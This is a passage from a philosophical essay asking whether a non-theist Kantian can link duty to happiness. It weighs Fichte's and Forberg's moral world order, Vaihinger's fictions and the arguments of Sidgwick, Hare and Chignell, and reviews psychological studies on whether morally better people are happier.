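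But acting from respect means setting one's happiness aside, and this can produce what Mudd calls *practical* alienation. Human beings have bodies and attachments as well as reason, so they cannot help wanting to be happy, and what they want is often permissible. If doing right repeatedly leaves those wants unmet, with no hope of meeting them, a person may be unable to see how a moral life could fulfil her nature as a whole. Korsgaard can explain why Agatha's decision belongs to all of her, but Mudd argues that it still leaves her wish to keep the children safe unsatisfied.

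On this reading, Kant brings in the highest good to help people keep their confidence in a moral life when it demands so much sacrifice, not to justify morality, which needs no such help. They can then picture a world in which the same conduct satisfies their reason and their other needs. Since this picture requires God and an afterlife, Mudd concludes that ethics alone cannot secure the link between duty and flourishing.

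That is right if securing the link means ensuring that every good person's whole nature finds fulfilment. Mudd also rejects the weaker idea of seeking the highest good without being able to attain it, because reason cannot consistently require people to seek the unattainable. Taylor's example of a runner who trains for a four-minute mile and gets faster without ever running one gives us a reason to doubt this. Practical alienation also varies in severity. A nurse in a decent hospital works hard for other people, likes some of them, gets paid and goes home to her family. Duty sometimes spoils her weekend, but it does not estrange her from half of her nature. Although they came too late to help Agatha, secular institutions can therefore prevent much practical alienation.

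### Flourishing in place of happiness

A non-theist can describe Agatha's position more accurately by widening happiness to flourishing. On Kant's definition of happiness, her refusal only harmed her, apart from giving her a consolation that he does not count as happiness. In terms of flourishing, she can say that lying would have harmed her too, because she would have become a person who betrays neighbours, which matters to how her life goes as well as to whether she did right. She can also say that the man who has trained himself to want nothing is badly off.

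The wider word "flourishing" is misleading if someone uses it to claim that good people flourish after all. If acting well is part of flourishing, a good person flourishes in one respect by definition. Anyone who treats that respect as the whole has returned to the Stoic view that virtue is happiness, with "flourishing" substituted for "happiness". Aristotle was more careful, holding that a good person could never become truly wretched but refusing to call someone blessed who suffered the misfortunes of Priam, the king of Troy, who lost his sons and his city.

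The constitutive link between acting well and flourishing does not answer Kant's original question, which was whether people who deserve to be happy will be happy. If a stranger offered to get Agatha's children out of the country, she would accept at once, mainly for their sake. Her own life would go better too, and having told the truth would not make the offer any less welcome to her. Her children did not refuse anything, but they are in danger because of her integrity. That integrity may be a good in her life, but the children have no share in the kind of flourishing that consists in having acted well.

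## Are morally better people in fact happier?

Few people have to choose, as Agatha does, between wronging a neighbour and endangering their own children. Most moral choices are smaller, such as whether to own up to a mistake at work, and good people might benefit from those even though Agatha suffers. Evidence about actual people can test whether they generally do. Until recently, most of this evidence concerned kindness, and psychologists knew much less about honesty or fairness.

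### Reputation and well-being

*Are moral people happier?* (Sun, Wu and Goodwin, 2025) compared people's moral reputations with their own reports of how their lives were going. Sun explains in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* that, to get a list of moral traits, they first asked Americans which personality traits mattered most morally. The answers were compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability.

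People may flatter themselves about such traits, so the researchers asked others to rate them. Friends, relatives and partners rated two samples of American students, of 221 and 286. In China, 711 employees rated their coworkers. To reach people at the moral extremes, the researchers also asked Americans to name two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two in between. Of the people named, 281 reported on their own well-being and suggested acquaintances who could rate their character again.

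All these people reported how often they had good and bad feelings and how satisfied they were with life, which together are fairly close to happiness in Kant's sense. They also reported how meaningful they found their lives, which is closer to flourishing. People with better moral reputations generally reported more happiness and more meaning, although in one of the two student samples they reported more meaning but not more happiness. The link was about as strong for integrity as for kindness, which is mildly surprising, since one might expect honesty to make more enemies.

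The link between morality and happiness generally held when Sun and colleagues controlled for religiosity. Religious people might be happier for other reasons and also have better reputations, which would produce a link even if morality didn't contribute to happiness. The control makes this explanation less likely, but it does not show that the link is as strong for atheists as for believers. That would require comparing the two groups.

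The link also generally held when the researchers allowed for how much the raters liked the person, which matters because people tend to see virtues in those they like, and perhaps in anyone who seems cheerful. But reputation is an uncertain guide to character. *What is the moral person like?*, by Pringle, Sun and Carlson, studied 458 people and separated what a person and her acquaintances agreed on about her moral character from what only she or only they saw. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, people whom both sides considered moral were more generous in a game about contributing to a common fund, but they did not necessarily have greater well-being. This counts somewhat against the general tendency, because a judgement that both sides share is probably better evidence of character than one that only acquaintances hold.

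Studies that ask people about their own morality also find a link. *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* combined 27 studies of how much people see being moral as part of who they are, and found an average correlation of 0.27 with well-being, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59 in every 100 people with an above-average moral identity also have above-average well-being, compared with 41 of the rest. Some of this link may come from people who describe everything about themselves favorably.

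### Does goodness make people happier?

Sun cautions that these studies on reputation show only that morality and well-being go together. Unhappiness might make people morally worse by leaving them too preoccupied with their own distress to care much about others. Or a secure childhood might make people both kinder and more cheerful.

*Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American service company, using questionnaires and medical insurance claims. Employees who rated their own moral character more highly had 21 to 51 per cent lower odds of later depression, depending on the aspect of character. Weaker evidence linked putting off pleasures to lower odds of anxiety. Because the ratings came before the depression, it is less likely that depression explains the poorer ratings, but a cheerful temperament could still explain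 both the higher ratings and the lower odds of depression.

Comparing a person with herself at different times controls for temperament better. *Is Virtue Good for You?* (2025) does this for compassion, patience and self-control, which seem unlikely to be pleasant because people need them mainly when something is going wrong. Adolescents answered questions at random moments and adults reconstructed the previous day, which gave 43,164 moments from 1,218 people. The moments that called for these virtues were less pleasant than others. But one of the researchers explains in Good's *New study suggests compassion, patience, and self-control are great 'selfish' choices* that people tended to feel better than usual when they showed more of these virtues than usual. Among the adults, the virtues were clearly linked to finding life meaningful, but their link to pleasant and unpleasant feelings was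 more complicated.

This result is encouraging, because self-control is the closest thing these studies measure to what Kant means by virtue, though he would add that a cool-headed villain has it too. The direction of cause is still unclear, since people also find it easier to be patient on a good day.

### Small gifts and larger ones

Experiments can settle whether helping causes happiness or the other way round, because the researchers decide at random who helps. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 students five or twenty dollars and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier at the end of the day. The result became famous, but the sample was very small.

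Aknin, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?*, tested the idea again with much larger groups. In their first experiment, 712 students bought a small bag of treats for themselves or for a sick child in hospital, and those who bought for a child felt happier just afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults remembered a time they had spent money on themselves or on someone else, and which one they remembered made no difference to their happiness. A third experiment, with 5,199 people and changes meant to hold their attention better, found a small difference in favour of spending on others.

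In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022) stayed closer to the original study. They gave 133 students ten dollars each and found no significant difference on the original measure, which combined general happiness that day with feelings such as being alert or proud. They also asked how happy the students were immediately after spending the money. On that question, students who bought something for another person averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for those who bought something for themselves. The original researchers pointed out that even 133 people were probably too few to detect the effect reliably. The most likely reading of all these experiments is that a small gift cheers up the giver for a short time.

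The students were also spending the experimenters' money. In an earlier paper, Aknin and colleagues quote the investor Warren Buffett, who pledged 99 per cent of his fortune to charity and said he "couldn't be happier with that decision". Buffett admitted that his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted, whereas other people give up films and dinners out to donate.

Bownds (2020) describes an experiment with higher stakes by Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber. Each participant either triggered a donation large enough to save one life on average or received money instead. Saving a life made people happier at first, but the effect later reversed. Falk and Graeber explain that giving to others requires giving up something else, and that this loss can itself lower happiness. A duty that demands a real sacrifice is more like this experiment than like buying a bag of treats, though even these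 participants gave up only money they would have received from the experiment.

*Rewards of Kindness?* (2020), by Bryant Hui and colleagues, combined 201 surveys and experiments on helping and well-being and found an average correlation of 0.13. By the same calculation as before, about 54% of people who help more than average are also happier than average, compared with 46% of the rest. Verywell Mind's *Acts of kindness can aid well-being, study shows* reports that helping was more strongly linked to a sense of meaning than to happiness. Hui also says in Medical Xpress' *When doing good boosts health, well-being* (2020) that giving beyond some ideal level might harm the giver.

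According to *Caring and sharing*, a chapter in the 2025 World Happiness Report, helping seems to benefit helpers most when they have a caring connection with the other person, choose freely to help, and their help has a clear positive result. Agatha's situation meets hardly any of these conditions. She does not much like her neighbour, the official forced the choice on her, and the regime can probably find another witness.

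### Living among people one can trust

*Caring and sharing* also uses a survey that asked people around the world how likely they would be to get a lost wallet back if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. People who expected to get it back were happier. This expectation had almost twice as large an effect as how often people donated, volunteered or helped strangers. Expecting kindness also predicted happiness better than having suffered major harms or expecting them.

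In the helping game, a person gained far more from living among helpers than she could gain or lose by her own decision to help. The wallet figures support the same conclusion, although cheerful people may simply expect better of others.

People also tend to trust one another too little. When researchers dropped wallets, people returned them about twice as often as the public expected, according to the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2025*. Many people could therefore be happier if they learned how decent their neighbours are. According to the same report, misfortune reduces people's happiness less where they believe others are kind. This supports Reath's advice to change the conditions under which people act, since a good person who falls ill or loses her job will suffer less in such a society. In Agatha's country, however, people are probably right to expect little from a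 police officer.

### When doing right is expensive

Whistleblowers resemble Agatha more than people who volunteer or return wallets do. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers who had gone to an inspectorate, the press or some other outside body after complaints at work achieved nothing. About 80 per cent reported very negative effects on their work and wages, and almost half reported the same for their family life. About 45 per cent had anxiety, depression or other mental health problems at a clinical level, roughly six times the rate in a comparable group.

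The researchers found these 27 people partly through organisations that advise whistleblowers. An accountant whose manager thanked her and corrected the books would have had no reason to contact one, so the group is not typical of everyone who reports wrongdoing. But their cases show how much harm can follow when someone does the right thing and the people with power resent it.

Moral behavior can make some people less happy even if it generally makes people happier. Suppose that honesty makes 990 people in every thousand happier by one point on a ten-point scale, and makes the other ten less happy by six points because they have to report a crime by their employer. The average gain is still 0.93 points. A survey of a few hundred people might include only two or three of those who became less happy, and a survey of coworkers could easily include none, because it would leave out anyone the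 firm had already dismissed.

ZME Science's *Goodness gracious, new study finds moral people are happier* mentions the backlash that whistleblowers face, but says that such burdens "don't cancel out the benefits", since the most moral people in the study by Sun and colleagues still reported the greatest well-being. That may be true of moral people on average, but the study did not examine whistleblowers separately, so it is no evidence about them. When Taher and colleagues (2025) distinguished ways of engaging with morality, they found that some were associated with better well-being and others with worse.

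### The missing motive

Better sampling would not remove a further Kantian reservation. Observers can report that someone keeps her promises, but not whether she does so from duty. Friends would rate the dutiful Agatha and the frightened one the same, and the dishonest steward's clients, who like and trust him, would rate him very highly. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* recommends humility about all attempts to measure how good people are, and finds similar though milder difficulties in measuring single traits such as honesty.

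How much the missing motive matters depends on why good people are happier. Sun suggests that it may be partly because others like and respect them. If so, anyone who seems good benefits, including the steward until the dishonesty is discovered. Someone who acts from duty benefits too, as long as people notice how reliable she is. Sun also suspects that honest people are happier because they have nothing to hide, which isn't true of the steward. Kind people may be happier because they enjoy other people's joy. Kant's grieving man would gain little from this, because he makes himself help when he feels no sympathy. Studies of kind people may therefore overstate how happy duty makes those who act from it alone.

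A secular Kantian can reasonably believe that in ordinary life good people are at least as happy as others, and probably a little happier. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that morality generally requires people to give up their happiness, but too weak to guarantee that becoming better will make any particular person happier. Parents can teach a child to be honest without worrying that they are making her miserable, at least in countries where people are rarely imprisoned for honesty.

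Agatha may well have been one of the happier people on her street before the official came. None of these studies followed anyone through a choice like hers. The Chinese engineers live under an authoritarian government, but their colleagues judged how they behaved at work, not whether they would defy the police. The Dutch whistleblowers come closest, but they had an inspectorate to complain to.

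## Could an impersonal moral order take God's place?

Surveys may show that good people tend to be happier, but they can't show that a particular good person, such as Agatha, will be. Kant thought only God could guarantee that her happiness would match her virtue. A non-theist who still wants that guarantee needs something else to provide it.

### A smaller god

Even if Kant is right about duty and the highest good, a lesser deity, a group of them or a karmic law might match happiness to virtue. Englert and Chignell call this the "shrunken God" objection. The philosopher Friedrich Karl Forberg, whose 1798 essay Alkazemi translates in *Utvikling av religionsbegrepet*, thought it needn't matter to religion whether one god or several ruled the world, as long as they ruled morally.

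Kant still insisted in 1793 on a "higher, moral, most holy, and omnipotent Being". He needs one because he wants happiness to match virtue exactly. If we ask only that Agatha and her children be happy in the end, a god with rather less knowledge and power would be enough. It would have to outlast the regime, reach people after their deaths and have no rival able to stop it. If a committee of gods did the job, its members would also have to agree. But this hardly helps non-theists, since they don't believe in lesser gods either.

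### A law with nobody behind it

A karmic law looks more promising. Under such a law, as usually understood, good actions bring good results to the person who did them, often in a later life, without anyone deciding that they should. Kant cannot rule this out, since he admits that people cannot prove it impossible for the laws of nature to match happiness to virtue. Fonnesu (2022), in *The Highest Good and Its Crisis in Kant's Thought*, takes this admission seriously because Kant also has to allow for good people who believe in neither God nor a future life. But the admission only leaves a karmic law possible and gives no reason to believe in one.

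A law can explain things without anyone having planned it. Gravity explains the tides by connecting them with masses and distances that people can measure separately, and it also explains why apples fall. But a law that virtue brings happiness connects only virtue and happiness, and that connection is what needed explaining. If Agatha asks why she will be happy, telling her that good people always are in the end only repeats the claim in a more general form.

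Such a law would also have to work unlike any that scientists have found. Agatha needs rent and news of her children, a farmer needs rain, and a musician needs a better trombone. These things have nothing physical in common and are alike only in that somebody wants each of them. A mind could recognise that and arrange for each person to get the right one, but it is hard to see how anything without a mind could do so.

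Theism therefore offers the better explanation, if it is true. This explanation is incomplete, because theists cannot say how God would arrange these things or why God exists. But people understand in general how someone's purpose can coordinate different events, as when twelve guests each find a suitable present under the tree.

Belief in God and belief in a karmic law are about equally well supported. Kant's argument from duty, if it worked, would support both about equally, and the fact that good people often suffer counts against both. The karmic view doesn't require a divine person, but it does require a wholly unfamiliar kind of law. Someone who gives up belief in God for lack of evidence should give up belief in the karmic law for the same reason.

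A karmic law also has a moral drawback. If it matches happiness exactly to conduct over a series of lives, Agatha's children must be suffering for something they did before they were born. A theist who expects God to compensate them later doesn't have to say that.

Englert and Chignell also think that many people would find a godless moral order impressive but not enough to sustain them. Such people want someone who knows about their efforts, cares about them and might forgive their failures. Some strands of the Indian tradition of Vedanta hold that, depending on their temperament, some people can live morally without theism, while others need to picture good conduct as worship that the god Krishna encourages. This may well be true, but it concerns which belief helps people more, and Agatha also wants to know which belief is correct.

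### Fichte's living order

In "On the Ground of Our Belief in a Divine World-Governance" (1798), Johann Gottlieb Fichte identified God with the moral order of the world. According to *Das Göttliche. Der Atheismusstreit und die Wende im Denken Fichtes* (2017), he denied that the divine is a substance or a person.

Fichte thinks that people already accept the moral order when they accept a duty. If Agatha seriously believes she has a moral task, she cannot also believe that carrying it out would achieve nothing. She also doesn't need to infer that someone set the order up. Fichte argues that people know personality and consciousness only from their own case, where both are limited, so a God who had them would be one more finite being.

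He would therefore reject the complaint that his order only restates what it should explain. He thinks belief in it is part of taking duty seriously, not a hypothesis about why things happen. But this relies on the step Mackie criticised in Kant, inferring what the world must be like from what people ought to aim at. Like Willaschek's student with his test, Agatha can take her duty seriously while thinking it quite possible that nothing will come of it.

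Suppose Fichte is right anyway. *The Palgrave Fichte Handbook* describes his moral world order as assuring the "intelligible efficacy of the good will", where "intelligible" means belonging to an order that people can think of but not observe. Agatha's refusal would then count towards the success of the good, even if people can see only a witness in prison and a neighbour whom the regime convicts on other evidence.

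This guarantee does not cover Agatha's happiness. *The Religious Beliefs of the Educated Classes in Protestant Germany* contrasts Kant's view that morality makes people worthy of happiness with Fichte's view that morality is enough to make the kingdom of God real, if only by an endless process. Fichte does expect a good person to accept gladly whatever follows from doing her duty, but that is closer to the Stoics' contentment than to happiness in Kant's sense. Agatha could have it while her flat stayed cold. Fichte offers her a great deal if she cares most about whether honesty will prevail, but he offers much less to someone who wants to know whether she will see her children again.

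### Forberg and the atheism dispute

Fichte wrote his essay in response to Forberg's "Development of the Concept of Religion", and both appeared in the philosophical journal that Fichte co-edited. Forberg defines religion as a practical belief in a moral government of the world and asks whether this belief could come from experience, theory or conscience.

He thinks experience suggests, if anything, that a good spirit and an evil one are fighting over the world and that the evil one usually wins. He wonders whether attempts to defend Satan for allowing good could fail any worse than attempts to defend God for allowing evil. Theoretical proofs do no better, because even if the order in nature had an architect, a skilful architect need not be a moral ruler.

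That leaves conscience. A good person wants good to prevail over evil, and feels bound to work for it without knowing whether it can. Forberg compares this with scholarship, where scholars argue with and correct one another as if error might one day disappear. He expects that it never will, because people's minds differ too much, but he doesn't conclude that scholars should stop.

On this basis Forberg argues that nobody has a duty to believe that a moral ruler exists, only to *act* as if they believed it. In a discussion they may take the side of the theist or the atheist as they please. He ends with a list of questions and short answers. He says that it is uncertain whether God exists, that an atheist can certainly have religion, and that it is uncertain whether the kingdom of God will ever appear on earth, though experience suggests it is unlikely. Finally, he asks whether practical belief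 is more a playful idea than a serious one, and leaves the reader to decide.

Forberg's advice seems to be serious, at least for some kinds of conduct. A reformer who assumed that all reform must fail would never start, and she has no excuse for assuming this, since she doesn't know it. Agatha has less use for the advice, because her duty not to lie is the same whatever she assumes about the outcome. Forberg gives neither of them any assurance, and openly says he has none.

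An anonymous pamphlet, written as a father's letter to his student son, accused both philosophers of atheism, and the Elector of Saxony condemned the issue of the journal. Fichte defended himself publicly and threatened to resign from the University of Jena if his own government reprimanded him. It did so in the spring of 1799, and he lost his post. In an open letter that year, the philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi objected that goodness and truth must rest on something beyond the person who judges them. As Alkazemi explains, the letter helped popularise the word "nihilism".

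Fichte's critics were right that he removed much of what ordinary believers meant by God, including someone who could hear Agatha's prayers. That made him a poor defender of the Church's teaching, but it has no bearing on whether a moral order exists.

### Kant's late doubts

Kant's own confidence may have weakened during the 1790s. Fonnesu sees Kant's highest good as a moral version of Leibniz's best possible world, and so as an answer to the problem of theodicy, which is how to reconcile a wise creator with the evils people observe. But in a 1791 essay, Kant declared that all philosophical attempts at theodicy had failed. He wrote that no difficulty strikes the mind as starkly as the apparent lack of justice in the world. He admired the biblical Job, who offers no theory of his misfortunes and says only that God does as he wills, but is at least sincere.

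Fonnesu concludes that Kant came to believe his own project had failed along with the others, and that the highest good then lost its central place in his system. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, for example, Kant describes virtue as its own reward and applies the phrase "highest good" to perpetual peace between states.

The evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Kant still said in 1793 that people must postulate an omnipotent being, and towards the end of the *Metaphysics of Morals* he said they have reason to hope for happiness if they don't make themselves unworthy of it. The failure of theodicy need not have troubled him so much, because the attempts he criticises try to defend God against what people experience, whereas his own argument starts from duty. Fonnesu is more convincing about Kant's growing interest in what political institutions could do to make morality effective.

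The apparent injustice that troubled Kant is, if anything, harder to explain with an impersonal moral order than with God. Job can suppose that God has reasons he doesn't know about. Someone who believes in a law without a lawgiver has no one to attribute such reasons to, so when an honest woman goes to prison, the believer can only say that the law has not yet taken full effect.

### Progress as a guarantor

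History might do some of what Kant wanted from God. In *Idea for a Universal History*, he suggests that people's rivalries gradually push them towards lawful societies, though hardly anyone intends this. For example, people who keep fighting over the same land eventually have reason to accept a court. Kant calls this a plan of nature, but a secular reader can accept the mechanism without believing that nature has a plan.

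Unlike the karmic law, this is a real explanation, because it describes a causal process that historians can check. Some evidence also supports it, since many countries that once had no independent courts now have them. But it explains why societies might become more just, not why happiness should go to the people who deserve it. Progress also leaves out everyone who dies before it arrives, like the early builders in Kant's comparison.

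The improvement isn't certain either. Rivalry can also destroy courts, and Agatha's regime may have replaced a better government. According to Englert and Chignell, Kant thought in 1798 that even future generations would never be guaranteed to act well. Deepening people's moral character would take "a kind of new creation". Englert and Chignell add that if humanity must last for ever to complete its progress, one may wonder how naturalistic the story is.

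Without Kant's plan, progress is a trend that people can strengthen or reverse. A secular Kantian has better grounds for believing in progress than in a karmic law, but must expect less from progress.

### Useful fictions

The German Kant scholar Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) proposed keeping the moral order while admitting that it doesn't exist. In *The Philosophy of As If* (1911), he asks how people get correct results from ideas they know to be false. He distinguishes hypotheses, which have to be checked against reality, from fictions, which need only be useful. As Neuber explains in *Vaihinger, Scholz und die Religionsphilosophie des Als Ob*, Vaihinger took Kant's "I believe in God" to mean "I act as if God really existed". Using theoretical reason, Vaihinger concluded that a moral world order was an empty though beautiful concept, but he thought people should still act as if there were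 one.

Vaihinger devoted a chapter to Forberg's religion and regarded it as the purest form of the idea. He quotes a defence from 1799 in which Forberg asks whether people might set themselves a goal for the sake of walking, to learn which direction to go rather than where the road ends. An important difference between them is that Forberg thinks nobody knows whether the world has a moral ruler, while Vaihinger thinks it has none.

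The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* reports that most Kant scholars reject this as a reading of Kant and side with Erich Adickes, who accused Vaihinger in 1927 of ignoring countless passages that contradict it. Vaihinger had, however, conceded that many passages demand a different reading. The philosopher Heinrich Scholz objected in 1921 that Kant's question about religion was "What may I hope?", and that a religion directed by a known fiction was a caricature. Vaihinger later granted critics of this kind that his view was paradoxical, but he said the world is paradoxical too, since people feel that moral values matter more than anything while nature and history destroy them with hardly any regard.

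Scholz's question about hope is the important one here, and a known fiction can sometimes support an expectation. Astronomers can predict the earth's path very well while treating the sun and the earth as points, which they know to be false, because the size they ignore makes hardly any difference to the result. But if Agatha acts as if God will compensate her, she ignores that, on Vaihinger's view, nobody will. That fact determines whether she gets any compensation, so the fiction can't support her expectation of it.

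Vaihinger would not have disagreed, because he denied that an idea's usefulness shows it to be true. His fiction may help someone act, as long as she doesn't rely on it for anything only a real God could do. Agatha might find it easier to refuse the official if she imagined that God would look after her children, but she would still need to find a relative to take them in.

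## Is it unreasonable to keep doing one's duty without assurance about happiness?

Even if a relative takes the children in, Agatha has no assurance that their lives or hers will go well. Some philosophers think it unreasonable for a person in her position to keep putting duty first. Others think it reasonable but doubt that many people could keep it up. These objections need different answers, because a sound plan can still be too exhausting to carry out.

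### Sidgwick's divided reason

Henry Sidgwick charged his own theory with unreasonableness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he described two principles that seemed to him equally reasonable. Each person is a separate individual with one life, so it makes sense for her to care especially about how that life goes. But from what he calls the point of view of the universe, nobody's happiness matters more than anybody else's, so it makes sense to aim at the greatest happiness of everyone, whatever one loses by it. He could find no argument that would oblige a consistent egoist to become impartial, or an impartial person to become an egoist.

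Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. When the principles conflict, reason recommends two incompatible actions, and he thought the stronger non-rational impulse would then decide what the person did. He did not think that removing the conflict was reason enough to believe in a god who rewards virtue.

Sidgwick's idea of duty differs from Kant's. If Agatha's family would lose more from her refusal than her neighbour would gain, duty in Sidgwick's sense might even require her to lie. But the problem remains on Kant's view, because Agatha still has a reason to refuse the official and a reason to protect her own happiness.

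A Kantian can reply that these reasons do not have equal authority. Kant allows people to pursue their own happiness, but only within the limits of duty. A referee may badly want one side to win, and may cheer for it on his day off, but his wish is no reason to give or refuse a penalty. If his decision makes that side lose, he loses something he cared about but does not contradict himself. On this view, Agatha loses a great deal through the conflict between duty and happiness, but she is not unreasonable.

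Sidgwick would rightly object that this assumes what it has to prove, because an egoist doesn't accept that duty ranks higher than self-interest. Kantians need to defend that ranking, as Korsgaard tries to do with her account of agency. But belief in divine rewards wouldn't justify it either. If God made refusal the best policy for Agatha, refusing would serve both duty and self-interest, so she wouldn't have to choose between them, but this wouldn't show which ranks higher.

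### Hare on faith in providence

The philosopher John Hare accepts that duty comes first but still thinks that morality is unstable without faith. In *Morality and God*, he takes from the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus the idea that the human will is drawn both towards a person's own advantage and towards what is good in itself. People will always feel both desires, so the moral question is which they put first. Hare therefore replies to the Kantian that ranking the two settles which should take priority, but people who put duty first still want to be happy. To persevere, in his view, an agent must be able to believe that she need not do wrong in order to be happy.

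Hare argues that people would not aim at good things if they thought they would hardly ever achieve them. If an evil genius made every attempt to do good cause harm instead, Hare expects that people would stop trying. Hare adds that nobody achieves much alone, so each person must also believe that others can act well and succeed. Even giving the lecture depended on the people who made the paper and the drivers who avoided Hare's car. For Hare, these beliefs together amount to faith in Kant's self-rewarding morality, in which everyone's virtue makes roughly everyone happy.

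But people also persevere when they think most others are *not* virtuous. Hare gives the example of parents, who want their children to be happy as well as good and would teach virtue less wholeheartedly if they thought it would make the children miserable. Yet many parents go on teaching it without expecting their children to live among good people. Hare infers that these parents must believe something besides other people's virtue connects a person's virtue with her happiness. This belief is faith in providence, a moral order in or behind the universe, which Hare thinks Christian doctrine can explain.

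The evil genius gives people a reason to believe their efforts can do some good, which is much less than believing they will be happy themselves. Agatha wanted to avoid slandering her neighbour, and she did.

The parents may have a simpler reason, which is that they believe honest people usually do at least as well as others, even in a society with plenty of rogues. The surveys of moral people's happiness suggest that they are right. This tendency also explains why parents under dictatorships often hesitate, and teach their children what not to say at school. Their confidence seems to depend more on how the police treat honest people than on the order of the universe. Hare could object that a tendency doesn't help a child who turns out to be an exception, as Agatha was. That is true, but parents whose daughter joins the fire service accept a similar risk.

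### Can practical reason justify the belief?

Hare (2026), in *On Artistic and Moral Wisdom in the Theodicy*, uses Kant's 1791 essay on theodicy to defend faith in providence. Kant rejects nine attempts to justify God's government of the world, but Hare points out that Kant also rejects the case against it. Nobody can see how the world people experience relates to a highest wisdom, so experience can neither prove nor disprove that such a wisdom governs the world.

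Hare thinks practical reason may then settle the matter. For Kant, people have a single faculty of reason with a theoretical and a practical use. If theoretical reason could show that providence was impossible, nobody should believe in it. Since it cannot, it has to accept what practical reason needs, even though it did not establish this itself. Hare adds that this would be illegitimate if people wanted only to be happy, because belief in God would then be the wish-fulfilment that Sigmund Freud took it to be. Kant thinks it legitimate because practical reason demands happiness in proportion to virtue, and the moral law binds people whatever they wish.

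Hare is right that Kant's argument differs from ordinary wishful thinking. But surviving the veto shows only that a belief is possible, and many mutually incompatible beliefs would survive it. The case for believing in God depends on whether practical reason needs that belief, which Kant tries to show by arguing from duty to God's existence. Someone who denies that duty requires the complete highest good to be possible has no such need.

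Hare's defence also gives Agatha less assurance than she might expect. God's purposes remain hidden, although Hare thinks that a moral God could not use anyone as a mere means. If God let Agatha's children suffer to display her integrity, he would be treating them much as the official does. Hare raises this difficulty about the gospel story in which Jesus says that a man was born blind so that God's works might be revealed in him, and suggests that the man's own salvation may be part of the work. Agatha could believe the same of her children, but she still wouldn't know whether they will eat this winter.

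A critic of Kant can use the same supposed dependence on God to reject his ethics altogether. Furner argues in *Rescuing Autonomy from Kant* (2023) that anyone who adopts the categorical imperative is committed to believing in God, and that because Kant gives no good argument for that belief, he gives no good reason to adopt the imperative. One of Furner's grounds is that Kant's test of imagining a maxim as a law of nature relies on the idea that nature has purposes. Some of Kant's examples may rely on it, but the false promise does not seem to, since we can explain what is wrong there just by noting that nobody would lend money if nobody repaid it.

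### The righteous Spinoza

Kant came to worry more about what happens to people who lose their faith but keep doing their duty. In the *Critique of Judgment*, he describes a righteous man who is convinced that there is no God and no future life. His example is Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher whom many of Kant's contemporaries considered an atheist. Such a man wants no reward for obeying the moral law and wishes only to do good.

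Kant describes a righteous man who does not believe in God and can achieve only so much by his own efforts. Nature helps him occasionally but never reliably. Though he is honest, peaceable and kind, he lives among deceit, violence and envy. The other good people he meets suffer poverty, disease and early death like other animals, until "one vast tomb engulfs them one and all". Kant says the man must either give up his end as impossible or accept, for practical purposes, that a moral author of the world exists. If he keeps thinking that the end is nothing, Kant argues, his respect for the moral law will weaken.

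Englert and Chignell think that the end Kant's righteous unbeliever would give up is being righteous. But Kant had said shortly before that an unbeliever who despaired of the final end would still be bound by every duty. It is more natural to read Kant as saying that the man would give up hope of a world where good people are happy. He could still tell the truth and keep his promises without that hope, so Kant has to add separately that losing it would weaken his respect for the moral law.

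That claim is about psychology. Kant usually describes a person who does wrong as preferring something else to duty, as when a borrower decides that a false promise suits him best. In *Kant on Despondent Moral Failure*, Moran (2023) argues that Kant can also recognise failures that don't involve such a preference. Despondency seems to be one of them, since a tired reformer may stop going to meetings without having found anything she would rather do.

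### Incentive and resolve

In *Demoralization and Hope*, Chignell (2023) bases an argument for religious faith on the danger of demoralisation. Chignell uses the word for two connected conditions. The first is despair at how unlikely it is that justice will be done soon or that one's own efforts will make any difference. This despair may lead to the second condition, a loss of the resolve to do what one still believes one ought to do.

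Chignell's argument depends on distinguishing an incentive from resolve. An incentive moves someone to act, and for Kant the moral law must be enough to do this. Resolve is the strength to keep to a decision. If the moral law requires a woman to give money to the poor, she has a sufficient reason to give whatever happens to the money. But if year after year she can't reasonably hope that any poor person benefits, she may find it harder to keep giving. Her reason is as good as before, but she is less able to act on it. Kant calls this weakness frailty, the mildest of the three forms of evil he finds in human nature.

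Chignell's *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* gives an everyday example. Many people think it is wrong to buy certain industrial products but buy them anyway, because one customer's refusal seems to have no effect on the industry. They are demoralised, but they have not changed their minds about what is right.

The religious argument concerns a person who would despair if she could not hope for the highest good, and whose resolve would weaken as a result, so being able to hope is morally important for her. To build her life on that hope, she must firmly accept that the highest good is possible, and Chignell, following Kant, thinks any account of how it is possible includes God and a future life. She is therefore morally justified in accepting that they exist, though she doesn't know that they do. Kant recommends saying "I am morally certain" that there is a God rather than "It is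 morally certain".

Chignell (2022), in *Kant, Wood and Moral Arguments*, had already preferred this reading to Wood's, on which unbelief makes moral action incoherent. Wood thinks the psychological argument is corrupt. In his view, accepting that God exists because the belief keeps one's spirits up is no better than taking a bribe to believe that seven is not a prime number, even if the benefit is a moral one.

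Chignell replies that the believer seeks help with her duty, not comfort or money, and that her acceptance is a voluntary, practical attitude rather than an ordinary belief. She should give it up if it turns out to do moral harm. She can adopt it only where the evidence for and against God is inconclusive, whereas there is plenty of evidence about whether seven is prime.

These conditions make the argument more reasonable than Wood allows, but they also limit whom it can help. If Agatha thinks the suffering of good people is strong evidence against God, she does not find the evidence inconclusive, so the argument does not permit her to set it aside. The argument may justify faith for an agnostic. But it only permits belief and does not require it, and someone whose resolve holds up without faith does not need that permission.

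### Who can manage without faith?

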